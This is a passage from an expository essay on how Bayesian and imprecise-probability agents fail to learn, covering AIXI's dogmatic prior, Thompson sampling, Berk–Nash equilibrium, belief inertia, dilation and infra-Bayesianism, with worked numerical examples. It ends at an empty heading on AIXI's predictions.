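Suppose that in every round an agent chooses between a safe option that pays 0.5 and an unknown option that pays 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise nothing. The agent doesn't know this probability and starts with a Beta(1,1) prior over it. It takes whichever option has the higher expected value in the current round, ignores what it might learn, and picks the unknown option if the two are equal. After s successes and f failures, it expects the unknown option to pay (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), which falls below 0.5 as soon as failures exceed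 successes. The agent then takes the safe option, learns nothing more about the unknown one, and so makes the same choice in every later round.

Let q be the probability that failures ever outnumber successes. The first trial fails with probability 0.3, which puts failures ahead. If it succeeds, failures must first draw level and then get ahead, and each of these steps has probability q. So q = 0.3 + 0.7q², whose solutions are 1 and 3/7. Successes pull ahead on average, so q is 3/7. In most runs where failures get ahead, the agent gives up after a single trial. Once it gives up, it loses 0.2 in every later round. Averaged over all runs, including those where it never gives up, the loss over 100,000 rounds is about 8,600.

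This agent's beliefs are sound. The truth is in its hypothesis space, its prior is uniform, and it isn't overconfident, since after one failure it still gives a probability of 1/4 to the unknown option being better. But it never acts on that doubt. If it tried the unknown option in about one of every hundred rounds in which it would otherwise play safe, its expected loss would total about 37, however long it continued. In worlds where the unknown option is worse, however, these trials would cause a small permanent loss.

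The agent could also avoid the problem by looking ahead. After one failure, ten more trials would lower its expected payoff by 1.7 compared with playing safe. Choosing the better-looking option after those trials would raise its expected payoff by 0.032 a round, or about 32 over the next thousand rounds, so by its own probabilities it should continue. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) makes the same point about short-sighted Bayesians in general, but adds that computing the fully far-sighted policy is intractable in most problems.

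### Far-sighted agents stop too

An agent that plans ahead perfectly can also stop learning while it is still wrong. The classic source for this finding is the economist Michael Rothschild's 1974 work. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) places that work in a literature showing that agents may optimally end up with false beliefs if experiments are costly.

The same two options illustrate this. Suppose the agent now looks ahead, but values a reward 1 per cent less for each round it has to wait. If its first four trials all fail, it expects a reward of only 1/6 from the unknown option, so it gives up 1/3 in expected reward by trying again. It gives a probability of 1/32 to the success rate being above one half. Even if one more trial revealed the rate exactly, the expected benefit over all later rounds would be only about 0.26, so the agent stops trying the option for good. Four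 failures at the start happen in 0.8 per cent of runs, so the far-sighted agent makes this mistake far less often than the short-sighted one. A more patient agent keeps trying for longer, but at any fixed discount rate some run of failures will make it stop.

This commitment is premature but not irrational, because the agent has weighed the value of that evidence and found it too small. A critic has to object to the prior or the discount rate, since the agent applied Bayes' rule correctly.

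### AIXI and the dogmatic prior

An agent that looks ahead can do much worse than this if it has a worse prior. The standard example is AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypothesis space contains every environment that a computer program could simulate, so the problem is realizable whenever the world is computable. Its prior favours environments with short programs. It updates by Bayes' rule and chooses its actions to maximise expected discounted reward. No computer could run AIXI, but its hypothesis space is about as broad as a precise agent's can be.

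The length of a program depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the choice of universal Turing machine. This choice hardly matters for a system that only predicts, because changing the machine changes the number of prediction errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that no such guarantee holds for an agent that acts. Their main construction is the dogmatic prior.

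The construction starts with any computable policy, such as always choosing the safe option, and an ordinary prior over all environments. It then adds a feared environment. While the agent follows the policy, this environment produces observations and rewards with exactly the probabilities that the ordinary prior assigns them. Once the agent deviates, the reward is 0 forever. The new prior gives weight 1/(1 + ε) to the feared environment and ε/(1 + ε) to the ordinary prior. If ε is 0.01, the feared environment gets about 99 per cent of the weight.

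Suppose the agent obeys. Whatever it observes was equally probable under both parts of the mixture, so Bayes' rule multiplies their weights by the same factor and the weight on the fear stays at 99 per cent. Disobedience is worth nothing if the fear is correct and at most 1 if it is not, so its expected value is at most 0.01. If the agent expects obedience to be worth more than that, it obeys again and still gets no evidence about the fear, because it could learn that nothing terrible follows from disobedience only by disobeying.

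In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a suitable dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow a policy that gets only a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing. Such a prior can also keep AIXI on any option whose average reward is above zero. In milder cases, the prior can put less than 99 per cent weight on the feared outcome. If obeying yields 0.5 a round and the agent would otherwise expect 0.7 from disobeying, any weight above 2/7 on disobedience yielding nothing is enough to make it obey.

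This comes close to what the critics mean by fragile learning. A spectator with the 99 per cent prior would lose at most about 4.6 nats more in total log loss than one with the ordinary prior, and the Turing machine that defines the 99 per cent prior needs at most 7 extra bits to simulate the ordinary machine. The prior is therefore only slightly worse for prediction, but an agent that uses it can permanently miss out on almost all the available reward. This can happen even though the true environment had positive probability from the start and AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy correctly.

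Pareto optimality is a weaker guarantee than it looks. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal when the class includes all computable environments, because for any policy there is an environment that rewards it and punishes the alternatives.

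The construction depends on the threat being permanent. Leike and Hutter note that a Bayes-optimal agent converges on the best behaviour in a class of problems where it can always return to any situation and looks further and further ahead. An agent that cares only about the next reward is also immune in the bit-prediction task, because the threat of later misery does not deter it.

Not assigning a probability to the feared environment would not solve the problem either. If an imprecise agent uses maximin and its credal set includes that environment, the worst expected value of disobedience is 0, so the agent obeys however implausible the environment is.

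### What Thompson sampling restores

In 1933 William Thompson suggested a way to keep exploring. The agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts as if that hypothesis were true, updates on the result and draws again. In the example with two options, an agent whose first trial failed has a 1/4 chance of drawing a success rate above one half, so it returns to the unknown option after about four rounds on average. After four failures the chance is still 1/32 a round, and it never reaches zero, so the agent never stops trying the unknown option permanently. An agent with the dogmatic prior would also eventually draw an environment in which disobedience pays, disobey, and find that its fear was false.

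Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) proved in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that Thompson sampling works in a very wide range of environments. Their agent acts on each hypothesis it draws for long enough to cover most of the future it cares about. If the truth is in a countable hypothesis space, the gap between the agent's prospects and the best prospects available from its current position shrinks to zero in expectation. If the agent can also recover from its mistakes, and its discounting is well behaved, its average regret per round shrinks to zero too. These results hold for any prior that gives the truth some weight. However, the theorem doesn't establish how fast the agent improves, and in one of the paper's examples the agent keeps making occasional serious mistakes forever.

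Thompson sampling can also explore too much. Leike and colleagues describe a problem in which a known option pays slightly less than 1, one of many other options pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. Suppose the known option pays 0.99 and there are 100 others. A Bayes-optimal agent that discounts future rewards enough always takes the known option, and over 100 rounds it loses 1 relative to always choosing the best option. Thompson sampling tries about 50 of the others before it finds the best one, and loses about 50. The Bayes-optimal agent falls behind only after some 5,000 rounds, so whether it committed too early depends on how long the problem lasts.

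More seriously, the guarantee about regret assumes that mistakes can be undone. If the world contains traps, no agent can guarantee low regret in every environment. The other guarantee still holds but means little, because once an agent is in a trap, all actions are equally bad and any of them counts as the best available. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent with this second guarantee has to explore every trap in case it contains treasure. The fear that makes the dogmatic prior absurd would protect an agent if the danger were real, and the agent cannot safely find out whether it is. This weakens the defenders' reply that agents should simply explore more.

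### When actions keep a wrong model alive

So far the truth has been among the agent's hypotheses. For misspecified spectators, Berk's theorem puts belief on the hypotheses closest to the truth, but for an agent which hypothesis is closest can depend on what it does. Esponda and Pouzo measure the distance of a hypothesis θ from the truth by

K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(x) × D(P_x ‖ Q_θ,x),

where σ(x) is how often the agent takes action x, P_x is the true distribution of results after that action, and Q_θ,x is what θ predicts. A hypothesis can be completely wrong about an action that the agent never takes, and this adds nothing to its distance.

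In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the agent behaves optimally given its beliefs, and it assigns all probability to the hypotheses that are closest to the truth given that behaviour. Its actions produce the data, and the wrong model that best fits those data makes the same actions optimal. Esponda and Pouzo proved that the finite problems they study always have such an equilibrium, and that if behaviour converges, it converges to one.

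This can go badly, for example, for a seller who charges either 5 or 10 euros and considers two models of demand, both wrong. In one, customers are loyal and barely sensitive to price, and in the other they are bargain hunters.

| | Average daily sales at 5 euros | Average daily sales at 10 euros | Better price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 12 | 5 | 5 euros |
| Loyal customers | 8 | 6 | 10 euros |
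| Bargain hunters | 13 | 3 | 5 euros |

A seller who is 90 per cent confident that customers are loyal charges 10 euros. Sales then average 5 a day, which is closer to the 6 predicted by the loyal-customer model than to the 3 predicted by the bargain-hunter model. If daily sales vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1, the odds in favour of the loyal-customer model typically grow by a factor of about 4.5 a day. A few poor days early on might lower the seller's confidence enough that it tries 5 euros. The data would then favour the bargain-hunter model, and the lower price would become permanent. Both prices are Berk–Nash equilibria, but one earns the seller 10 euros a day less than the other.

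Adding the missing hypothesis works here, as it did for the spectator with two wrong coins. If the seller also considers the true demand but thinks it a thousand times less likely than the loyal-customer model, it needs about two weeks of ordinary sales at 10 euros to change its mind, because the loyal-customer model is slightly wrong even at that price. But suppose that model had predicted 5 sales at 10 euros instead of 6. Then 10 euros would still be the best price under the model, and its prediction there would be exactly right, so no number of days at that price could distinguish it from the true demand. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. The seller would need both the right hypothesis and a reason to try the other price, like the agent with the dogmatic prior.

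### Wrong models and random exploration

Thompson sampling protects an agent much less when none of its models is true. Dai and colleagues analysed an agent that uses it with two options and two wrong models, each recommending a different option. If the results of each option support the model that recommends it, as with the seller above, the agent eventually settles on one model, and which one depends on chance. Exploration doesn't prevent this, because the agent explores less as its belief in the other model shrinks. If one model fits better whichever option the agent takes, the agent settles on that model, which may still recommend the wrong option. In the remaining case, the results of each option count against the model that recommends it, and the agent switches between the options for ever. In all three cases, the agent can keep losing a fixed average amount per round.

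The endless switching is the opposite of premature commitment, and an agent can lose fairly little by it. In Esponda and Pouzo's example, a seller charges either 2 or 10 and sells an average of 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one. The seller assumes that demand falls linearly with price, but allows only intercepts between 33 and 40 and slopes between 3 and 3.5. The line that fits the true averages has an intercept of 42 and a slope of 4.

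If this seller always charged 2, the best-fitting line would have an intercept of 40 and a slope of 3, which predicts revenue of 100 at the high price and 68 at the low one. If it always charged 10, every line that fit would predict more revenue at the low price. The only equilibrium is to charge 2 in 35 rounds out of 36 and 10 in the other, while believing that either price would earn about 67. True revenue is 68 at the low price and 20 at the high one, so the seller earns only about 1.3 less per round on average than if it always charged 2.

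Behaviour need not settle, so a theory of the long run has to cover more than equilibria. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which applies this theory to language models, sets out a more general notion called Berk–Nash rationalizability. One starts with all the actions and removes any that would not be optimal under any belief that best fits what the agent would observe from some mixture of the remaining actions. One repeats this until no more actions can be removed. Under suitable conditions, every action that a Bayesian agent keeps returning to survives this process.

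Both prices survive for the seller with loyal customers and bargain hunters. If that seller could also charge 20 euros, but both models predicted no sales at that price, 20 would be eliminated at once. This would happen even if customers would have bought plenty at 20 euros, because the test uses only the models' predictions for an action the agent doesn't take.

### Growing more cautious as the model fails

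An agent might notice that none of its models fits well and become more careful. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, studies an agent that updates its probabilities over models by Bayes' rule but suspects that all of them may be wrong. It evaluates an action under each model q by supposing that an adversary may replace q with some other distribution p, and must pay more the further p is from q:

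value under q = minimum over p of [expected payoff under p + D(p‖q)/λ]

The agent then averages these values over its models, using its current probabilities. If λ is close to 0, the penalty for distorting a model is very large and the agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian. If λ is very large, the agent plans for the worst case. Lanzani sets λ from the data, in proportion to the average gap in log-likelihood between the best of the agent's models and the best distribution in a much wider class. The agent therefore becomes more cautious if its models keep fitting the data badly and less cautious if they fit well.

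His simplest example is a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. The agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out, and it wins 1 if a bet is correct and loses 1 if it is wrong. It considers only 0.9 and 0.4 as the probability of heads. Because 0.4 is closer to the truth, an ordinary Bayesian ends up betting on tails and loses an average of 0.2 a toss. For Lanzani's agent, λ settles at 0.081/c, where the constant c measures the agent's tolerance of a poor fit. Betting on tails stops looking attractive once λ reaches about 0.41, so an agent with c below 0.2 stays out. It then avoids the losses but doesn't discover that betting on heads would win an average of 0.2 a toss. A precise agent that had included 0.6 among its hypotheses would have discovered this.

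Lanzani proves that, with a suitable c, an agent that adjusts its caution this way never has a long-run average payoff noticeably below what it could have guaranteed itself, and does nearly as well as possible if one of its models is nearly right. Maximising expected value under the posterior lacks the first property in some problems, and always preparing for the worst lacks the second.

When agents' models are wrong and their behaviour settles, those that are too slow to worry about their models end up in a Berk–Nash equilibrium, and those that worry too readily end up using a form of maximin. A properly calibrated agent may never settle. For instance, a central bank might follow a cautious policy whose results its models explain well, grow confident, try a bolder policy whose results they explain badly, and return to the cautious one.

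The two guarantees assume that the same model fits best whatever the agent does. This excludes problems like the abandoned option, where Lanzani says an impatient agent shouldn't be expected to do well. He reports that the guarantee for nearly correct models extends to these problems if the agent is patient enough. No single value of c suits every problem, so the designer still has to choose it in advance.

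### Prior, hypothesis space or exploration rule

The best way to find the cause of each failure is to ask which change would have prevented it. The short-sighted agent with the unknown option had a good prior and the right hypotheses, so it failed because of its exploration rule. For AIXI with a dogmatic prior, either a better prior or Thompson sampling is enough, provided that mistakes can be undone. If they can't, only a better prior would help, and there is no safe way to test the prior.

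The bettor who considered only 0.9 and 0.4 failed because its hypothesis space left out the truth. It saw every toss, even when it stayed out, so exploring would have given it no more information. The seller with two wrong models of demand failed for the same reason, and adding the true hypothesis fixes the problem while Thompson sampling doesn't. But if the wrong model happens to be exactly right about the price the seller already charges, adding the truth is not enough. The seller must also give the truth enough weight to make trying the other price worthwhile, or follow a rule that makes it try that price anyway.

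## How beliefs held as sets of probabilities learn, or fail to learn

An imprecise agent usually learns by applying Bayes' rule separately to every distribution in its credal set, dropping any that gave zero probability to what happened. For example, suppose a coin lands heads either 80 or 20 per cent of the time, and an agent's probability that it is the 80 per cent coin ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. Five heads in a row multiply the odds in favour of the 80 per cent coin by 1,024 under every distribution in the set, so the range shrinks to between 0.991 and 0.9999.

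How well an agent learns with a set of probabilities depends on how wide its initial set is. An agent that starts with one of the sets that represent ignorance most faithfully doesn't learn at all.

### Belief inertia

If the agent instead starts with the set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 for the 80 per cent coin, five heads still multiply each member's odds by 1,024. A member that began at odds of 1 to 1,024 rises only to even odds, and one that began at about 1 to 100,000 rises only to a probability of 1 per cent. After the update, the set again contains every probability from 0 to 1, because Bayes' rule leaves 0 and 1 where they are and changes the probabilities in between continuously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy proves that the set stays the same for any evidence that both hypotheses allow. Philosophers call this belief inertia.

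Each member of the set learns at the normal rate. A learner that gives the truth weight w has an excess log loss of at most ln(1/w), but a vacuous set has members for which w is arbitrarily small, so no single bound covers them all.

The same thing happens with a coin that could have any bias. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, imagines an agent that sees 500 heads and 500 tails, which looks like excellent evidence that the coin is nearly fair. If the agent's set contains every distribution over the bias, its probability for heads on the next toss still runs from 0 to 1. For example, a member that began as Beta(4009, 1) still gives heads a probability of 0.9.

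Some defenders of credal sets accept this. The statistician Peter Walley, whom the Encyclopedia quotes, called vacuous beliefs a trivial model of a trivial state of uncertainty and recommended sets that are only close to vacuous. The philosopher James Joyce argues, in a passage that Vallinder quotes, that someone who really knows nothing about the coin also knows nothing about how tosses should change their opinion of it. Joyce has a point, because anyone who concludes from the thousand tosses that the coin is nearly fair has assumed that priors like Beta(4009, 1) are unreasonable, which the tosses don't establish.

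Vallinder replies that the problem can't be confined to strange coins. Joyce's reason for using sets is that beliefs should not go beyond the evidence. An agent that follows this principle strictly must begin with every distribution compatible with having no evidence. Rules such as "match your belief to the chance, if you know it" constrain only what the agent should believe once it knows the chance. So the agent starts with vacuous beliefs about every claim that could be true or false, and they stay vacuous until the evidence logically settles the claim. Knowing that a friend loves spicy food would not narrow the agent's range of probabilities that he will order the hottest curry tonight.

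Rinard, in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, rejects vacuous beliefs, partly because they block learning and partly because they conflict with plausible comparisons of confidence. On the usual interpretation, an imprecise agent is more confident of one claim than of another only if every probability function in its set gives the first a higher probability. An agent with vacuous beliefs about a claim is then not more confident that a given ticket in a million-ticket lottery will lose than it is of that claim. According to the Encyclopedia, Rinard proposes modelling beliefs with narrower sets and accepting that the model is incomplete.

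But starting with a narrower range is not enough. Joyce mentions, without endorsing it, the idea of limiting every member's initial probability for heads to some range, say 0.1 to 0.9, and requiring every member to give some weight to each possible bias. Vallinder proves that the final interval will still cover the initial one. For example, Beta(5100, 900) meets both requirements. It starts at 0.85, and 500 heads and 500 tails move it only to 0.8. Members with the same starting probability but larger counts move even less. Vallinder suggests that learning becomes possible if the set contains only Beta distributions whose two counts have a limited ratio. This cannot be right as it stands, because limiting the ratio only limits the initial probability again, and the counts can still be arbitrarily large. Limiting the total of the two counts does work.

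Any such limit goes beyond the evidence. Critics made the same complaint about precise priors. Vallinder concludes that imprecise agents must either choose their initial sets partly subjectively or add structure to those sets, such as weights on their members. Bradley is more optimistic and argues that a large class of credal sets escapes inertia. Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, looks for a solution in requirements on the set as a whole.

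### Walley's bag of marbles

Walley himself limits the total with the imprecise Dirichlet model. His standard problem, in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, concerns a closed bag of coloured marbles whose contents are completely unknown. The agent doesn't even know which colours are possible, so Walley wanted its predictions not to depend on how it lists them, as they do with uniform priors.

Each prior in Walley's model acts like s imaginary draws, divided among the colours in some proportion. The number s is the same for every member of the set, while the division can be anything. Suppose that n of the first N real draws are red. A member that counts a share t of its imaginary draws as red gives the next marble a probability of (n + st)/(N + s) of being red. Since t runs from 0 to 1,

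lower probability of red = n/(N + s)

upper probability of red = (n + s)/(N + s)

Before any draws, the lower and upper probabilities of red are 0 and 1. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, quotes the sequence that Walley used: blue, green, blue, blue, green, red. After these six draws, with s = 2, the probability that the next marble is red is between 1/8 and 3/8, whether the agent has listed three colours or thirty. After ten draws with seven reds, it is between 7/12 and 9/12.

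The model avoids inertia because it is vacuous only about some questions. It allows any probability for red on the first draw, but with s = 2 it gives a probability of at most 1/3 that exactly one of the first two draws is red. If the agent knew that half the marbles were red, that probability would be 1/2. So the agent starts with a definite opinion that draws from the bag tend to resemble one another, which lets it learn from them.

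The width of the interval is s/(N + s), so s sets the speed of learning. To narrow the interval to 0.01, the agent needs 99 draws with s = 1, 198 with s = 2, and 9,900 with s = 100. A precise agent has to choose both the number of imaginary draws and how to divide them. The imprecise agent has to choose only the number, which is an improvement, but it can't learn from the bag which number to choose.

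The width of the interval measures only how much the choice of prior still matters, not how accurate the estimate is. After 1,000 draws with 700 reds, the model's interval for the next draw is 0.002 wide, but the standard error of the observed proportion is about 0.014. To see how far the true proportion could be from 0.7, the agent has to look at the spread of the individual distributions, as a precise agent would.

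The model also does not speed up recovery from error. Suppose an agent with s = 2 has seen 500 heads and 500 tails, and someone then swaps in a two-headed coin. The agent's upper probability for heads reaches 0.9 after 3,998 more tosses, and its lower probability does after 4,018. The precise agent with a Beta(500,500) prior needed 4,000. The imprecise agent is about as slow because every distribution in its set treats the coin's bias as constant.

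### Imperfect observations

Walley's model assumes that the agent sees each marble's colour correctly. In *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009) examine what happens if the agent sometimes misreads what it observes. In their main example, the agent wants to know what share of a population has a disease, but it sees only the results of a test that gives occasional false positives and false negatives. They prove that if the agent starts with Walley's set of priors, its probability that the next person has the disease ranges from 0 to 1 however many results it sees. This holds for any positive error rates.

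This happens because the set contains extreme priors, including some that make it almost certain that nobody is ill. If the test were perfect, a single positive result would rule that out, and every prior in the set would have to change. With an error rate of 1 per cent, the positive result could be an error. If 70 of 100 people test positive, the best-fitting proportion of ill people makes the results about 10^113 times as probable as if nobody were ill. But the set also contains a prior that gives odds of 10^120 to one in favour of almost nobody being ill, and even these results would hardly lower that probability.

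Piatti and colleagues show that the agent's lower probability of illness rises above 0 only if it sees a result that a healthy person could never produce, and its upper probability falls below 1 only if it sees one that an ill person could never produce. Consider a test that never gives a false positive but misses one ill person in ten. A positive result raises the lower probability, but the upper probability stays at 1 even if 990 of 1,000 people test negative.

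The theorem also covers many other sets of priors. If the data have positive probability under every possible proportion, and that probability varies continuously with the proportion, then the agent's beliefs about any quantity stay vacuous if they were vacuous before the data.

A precise agent with a uniform prior does not have this problem. From 70 positive results in 100, it concludes that about 70 per cent of people are ill, and a small error rate barely changes its estimate. By the standard that critics apply to precise agents, the near-ignorant agent's learning is fragile here, since admitting a one-in-a-million chance of error destroys its ability to learn. It would do much better if it falsely assumed that its observations were perfect.

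The agent could learn from an imperfect test if it excluded the extreme priors, for instance by requiring each outcome to get at least 1 per cent of the imaginary draws. But its initial upper probability for red would be 0.99 if it listed two colours and 0.90 if it listed eleven, so its beliefs would again depend on how it divides the possibilities. Piatti and colleagues recommend that statisticians look for initial beliefs that are weak but stronger than near-ignorance, and perhaps drop the requirement that beliefs stay the same when the possibilities are redescribed.

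### Dilation

With inertia, evidence fails to narrow an interval. Evidence can also widen one. Let X be the claim that a fair coin landed heads, and let Y be an unrelated claim about which the agent knows nothing. Every member of its credal set gives X a probability of 1/2, while the probability y of Y runs from 0 to 1. Someone who knows both answers now tells the agent whether X and Y agree, meaning that they are both true or both false. For each member,

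P(agree) = y/2 + (1 − y)/2 = 1/2

P(X | agree) = P(X and Y)/P(agree) = (y/2)/(1/2) = y

P(X | disagree) = 1 − y

Because y can be anything from 0 to 1, the new probability of X can be too. The agent knew the odds for the coin, but whichever answer it hears, it no longer knows them. This effect, called dilation, doesn't require complete ignorance of Y. If y runs from 0.4 to 0.6, the probability of X spreads over the same range.

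The philosopher Roger White thinks this shows that something is wrong with credal sets. He argues that if the agent knows its probability for X will soon run from 0 to 1, it should already have that attitude, but it starts at exactly 1/2. The news also seems irrelevant to the coin. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that the news is irrelevant only if the probability of Y is 1/2. Someone who is fairly sure of Y should take agreement as evidence for X, and someone who doubts Y should take it as evidence against X. A group of people with different opinions about Y would all start at 1/2 for X and then disagree, without any of them making a mistake. An agent that doesn't choose among these opinions ends up with the same range of probabilities for X as the group.

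The intervals also leave out part of what the agent has learned. After hearing "agree", every member gives X and Y the same probability, and after hearing "disagree", every member gives them probabilities that add up to 1. If the agent later finds out that Y is true, every member immediately becomes certain about X. Dilation is therefore not a lasting obstacle to learning if information about Y eventually arrives, but it matters if the agent must act before then. Suppose a maximin agent can choose between 40 euros and a ticket that pays 100 euros if the coin landed heads. It takes the ticket before hearing anything, but takes the 40 euros after hearing either answer. This raises the question of whether free evidence can be bad for the agent.

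Other philosophers and statisticians have tried to explain dilation away. The Encyclopedia reports that Hart and Titelbaum attribute it to the kind of evidence involved, since learning that two claims are either both true or both false has unintuitive effects even on an agent with precise probabilities. Gong and Meng see dilation as a sign of a badly specified statistical problem. Neither explanation makes the width of an interval a better measure of the amount of evidence, since here more information widened the interval.

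### Discarding members that predicted badly

The stubborn priors that cause belief inertia gave the data very low probabilities. A natural remedy is to remove these priors from the set, although the agent then does more than update each prior by Bayes' rule. The result depends on how the agent chooses which priors to remove.

Vallinder discusses a rule that discards any member of the set whose probability for the new evidence was below a fixed threshold, and points out that the order of the evidence can then matter. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and one member has a uniform prior over a coin's bias. If the agent sees two heads and then a tail, this member gives the three tosses probabilities of 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4, so the agent discards it. If the tail comes first, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, so the agent keeps it. The rule can also discard every member. If the agent learned the results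 of ten tosses at once, a member that assigns probability 1 to the coin being fair would give them a probability of 1/1024 and be discarded, though the agent would have kept it after learning the same results one toss at a time.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's maximum likelihood rule instead compares members with one another and keeps only those that gave the evidence the highest probability. The set never becomes empty, but the agent can commit itself far too early. After a single head, the agent with vacuous beliefs about the 80 and 20 per cent coins keeps only the member that assigned probability 1 to the 80 per cent coin from the start, because that member gave the head the highest probability. If the agent discards the other members permanently, it stays certain of the 80 per cent coin for ever. When the 20 per cent coin is the true one, the agent ends up permanently wrong one time in five,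 because that is how often the coin lands heads on the first toss.

A milder rule has the agent keep the original set. After each toss, the agent returns to that set, retains every member that assigns the whole record of tosses at least a tenth of the highest probability any member assigns it, and updates those members on the record. After one head, the agent's beliefs are still vacuous. Two heads narrow the probability of the 80 per cent coin to between 0.4 and 1, and five narrow it to between 0.991 and 1. The order of the tosses no longer matters, and the agent can reverse its opinion if tails come to outnumber heads.

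This cures inertia, but the fraction of one tenth is another arbitrary choice that determines how fast the agent learns. Vallinder objects that any such threshold goes beyond the evidence. The cure also doesn't help if no member of the set includes the right hypothesis, for instance that somebody may swap the coin.

The agent could also keep all the members and give them weights that change with the evidence, which Vallinder thinks promising. If it averaged the members using those weights, it would be a precise agent with a second-order distribution. It stays imprecise only if it uses the weights in some other way, such as to decide which members to consult. A more radical option is to replace Bayesian updating. *Evidentialism inertia and imprecise probability* defends a system by the philosopher Henry Kyburg in which Bayes' rule is a special case, and argues that the system avoids inertia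 in a wide range of circumstances.

### Hypotheses that are themselves sets

In infra-Bayesianism, a theory that grew out of Vanessa Kosoy's research on AI alignment, each hypothesis is itself a credal set, and the agent can have an ordinary prior over these hypotheses. To judge a plan, the agent finds the plan's worst expected value within each hypothesis and averages these values using the prior. A hypothesis can thus describe the part of the world the agent can predict and leave the rest open, which matters if the world is too complex for any of the agent's hypotheses to describe completely.

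Suppose an agent can bet on an endless sequence of bits. Each even-numbered bit is 1 with a fixed probability, either 80 or 20 per cent, and the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. Before each bit, the agent may bet on 0, bet on 1, or refuse to bet. A correct bet earns 1.10 and a wrong one loses 1. Whoever sets the odd bits may look at the bet first. An infra-Bayesian agent can consider two hypotheses, one for each probability. Each hypothesis contains every distribution in which the even bits are 1 with that probability, with no restriction on the odd bits.

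In the worst case every bet on an odd bit loses, so the agent refuses them all. On the even bits it learns as a precise agent would. If it gives the two laws equal prior weight, its total earnings average only about 1.75 less than those of someone who knew the law from the start, however long the sequence. It eventually earns 0.68 per even bit.

A precise agent that treats the odd bits as tosses of a coin with unknown bias does badly against an opponent that always makes its bets lose. The agent bets on whichever bit has been more common, and the opponent chooses the other one. This keeps 0s and 1s about equally common and the agent's probabilities close to 1/2, so at these odds it keeps betting and loses 1 each time. Adding the missing hypothesis helps, as it did elsewhere. If the agent had started with even a 1 in 1,000 probability that the odd bits always oppose its bets, about ten losses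 would make that hypothesis as probable as the coin. But a cleverer opponent could follow a rule that the agent had not included, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need to know what the opponent does.

Choosing by the worst case makes updating harder. Suppose a credal set has two members, A and B, which give an event E probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01. If E doesn't happen, the agent receives 0.5. If it does, the agent chooses between a safe payment of 0.4 and a gamble that pays 1 or nothing. Given E, the gamble has a 0.9 chance of paying under A and 0.1 under B.

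| | Value under A | Value under B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before E: plan to take the safe payment | 0.450 | 0.499 | 0.450 |
| Before E: plan to gamble | 0.700 | 0.496 | 0.496 |
| After E, Bayes' rule for each member: safe payment | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| After E, Bayes' rule for each member: gamble | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The agent plans to gamble but changes its mind when E happens, because B now determines the worst case. This happens even though E had only a 1 per cent chance according to B.

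Infra-Bayesianism prevents this by storing two things for each member. One is a scaled measure m, which is like a probability distribution except that its total can be less than 1. The other is an offset b, a fixed amount of value that the agent's remaining choices cannot change. The value of a plan f is

minimum over all pairs (m, b) of [m(f) + b]

where m(f) is the sum of the plan's payoffs weighted by m. When the agent observes E, it deletes from m every outcome in which E fails, and adds to b the value that those outcomes would have contributed. It doesn't scale each m back up to 1. After E, the measure for A has a total of 0.5 and an offset of 0.25, while the measure for B has a total of 0.01 and an offset of 0.495. The gamble is then worth 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70 under A and 0.001 + 0.495 = 0.496 under B, exactly as in the original plan, and the agent goes through with it. B still belongs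 to the set, but it has only 0.01 of its measure left with which to influence the choice.

The offset is essential because, without it, the gamble would be worth 0.001 in the worst case and the safe payment 0.004, so B would determine the choice precisely because it had predicted so badly. But the offset also makes the agent's choice after E depend on what it would have received if E had not happened. If that amount were 0 instead of 0.5, both offsets would be 0 and the agent would take the safe payment. The agent would have planned the same choice in advance, but this dependence means that its beliefs after an update depend on its goals as well as on the evidence.

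Infra-Bayesian agents use the worst case because it provides a guarantee. A class of hypotheses is learnable if a single policy can get arbitrarily close to the value that each hypothesis guarantees, provided the agent cares enough about the distant future. If the class is learnable and the prior gives weight to every hypothesis in it, the agent eventually gets at least the guaranteed value of any hypothesis that contains the true environment. The agent therefore only needs a set that contains the true environment, not an exact description of it. As usual, mistakes must be reversible. If the left-hand door is fatal under one hypothesis and the right-hand door is fatal under another, no policy does well under both, so the class is not learnable.

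This guarantee is weaker than one on regret in the usual sense, because it compares the agent's earnings with what its hypothesis ensures it can earn. In the example with the bits, that is 0.68 per even bit and nothing per odd bit. If every odd bit were 1, the best policy for the true environment would also earn 1.10 on each of them. The infra-Bayesian agent would keep refusing those bets, so it would earn an average of 0.55 less per bit than that policy while still meeting its guarantee. To do better, it would need a more specific hypothesis about the odd bits, as would a precise agent.

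Putting a prior over sets prevents one kind of paralysis. Suppose the agent gives 5 per cent of its belief to the hypothesis that anything could happen, including a catastrophe that no action would affect. The worst value under that hypothesis is the same for every plan, so it doesn't influence the agent's choices. If the agent instead put all these possibilities into one large credal set and used maximin, the catastrophe could be the worst case for every plan, and maximin would then rank all plans equally.

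### The probability missing from AIXI's predictions

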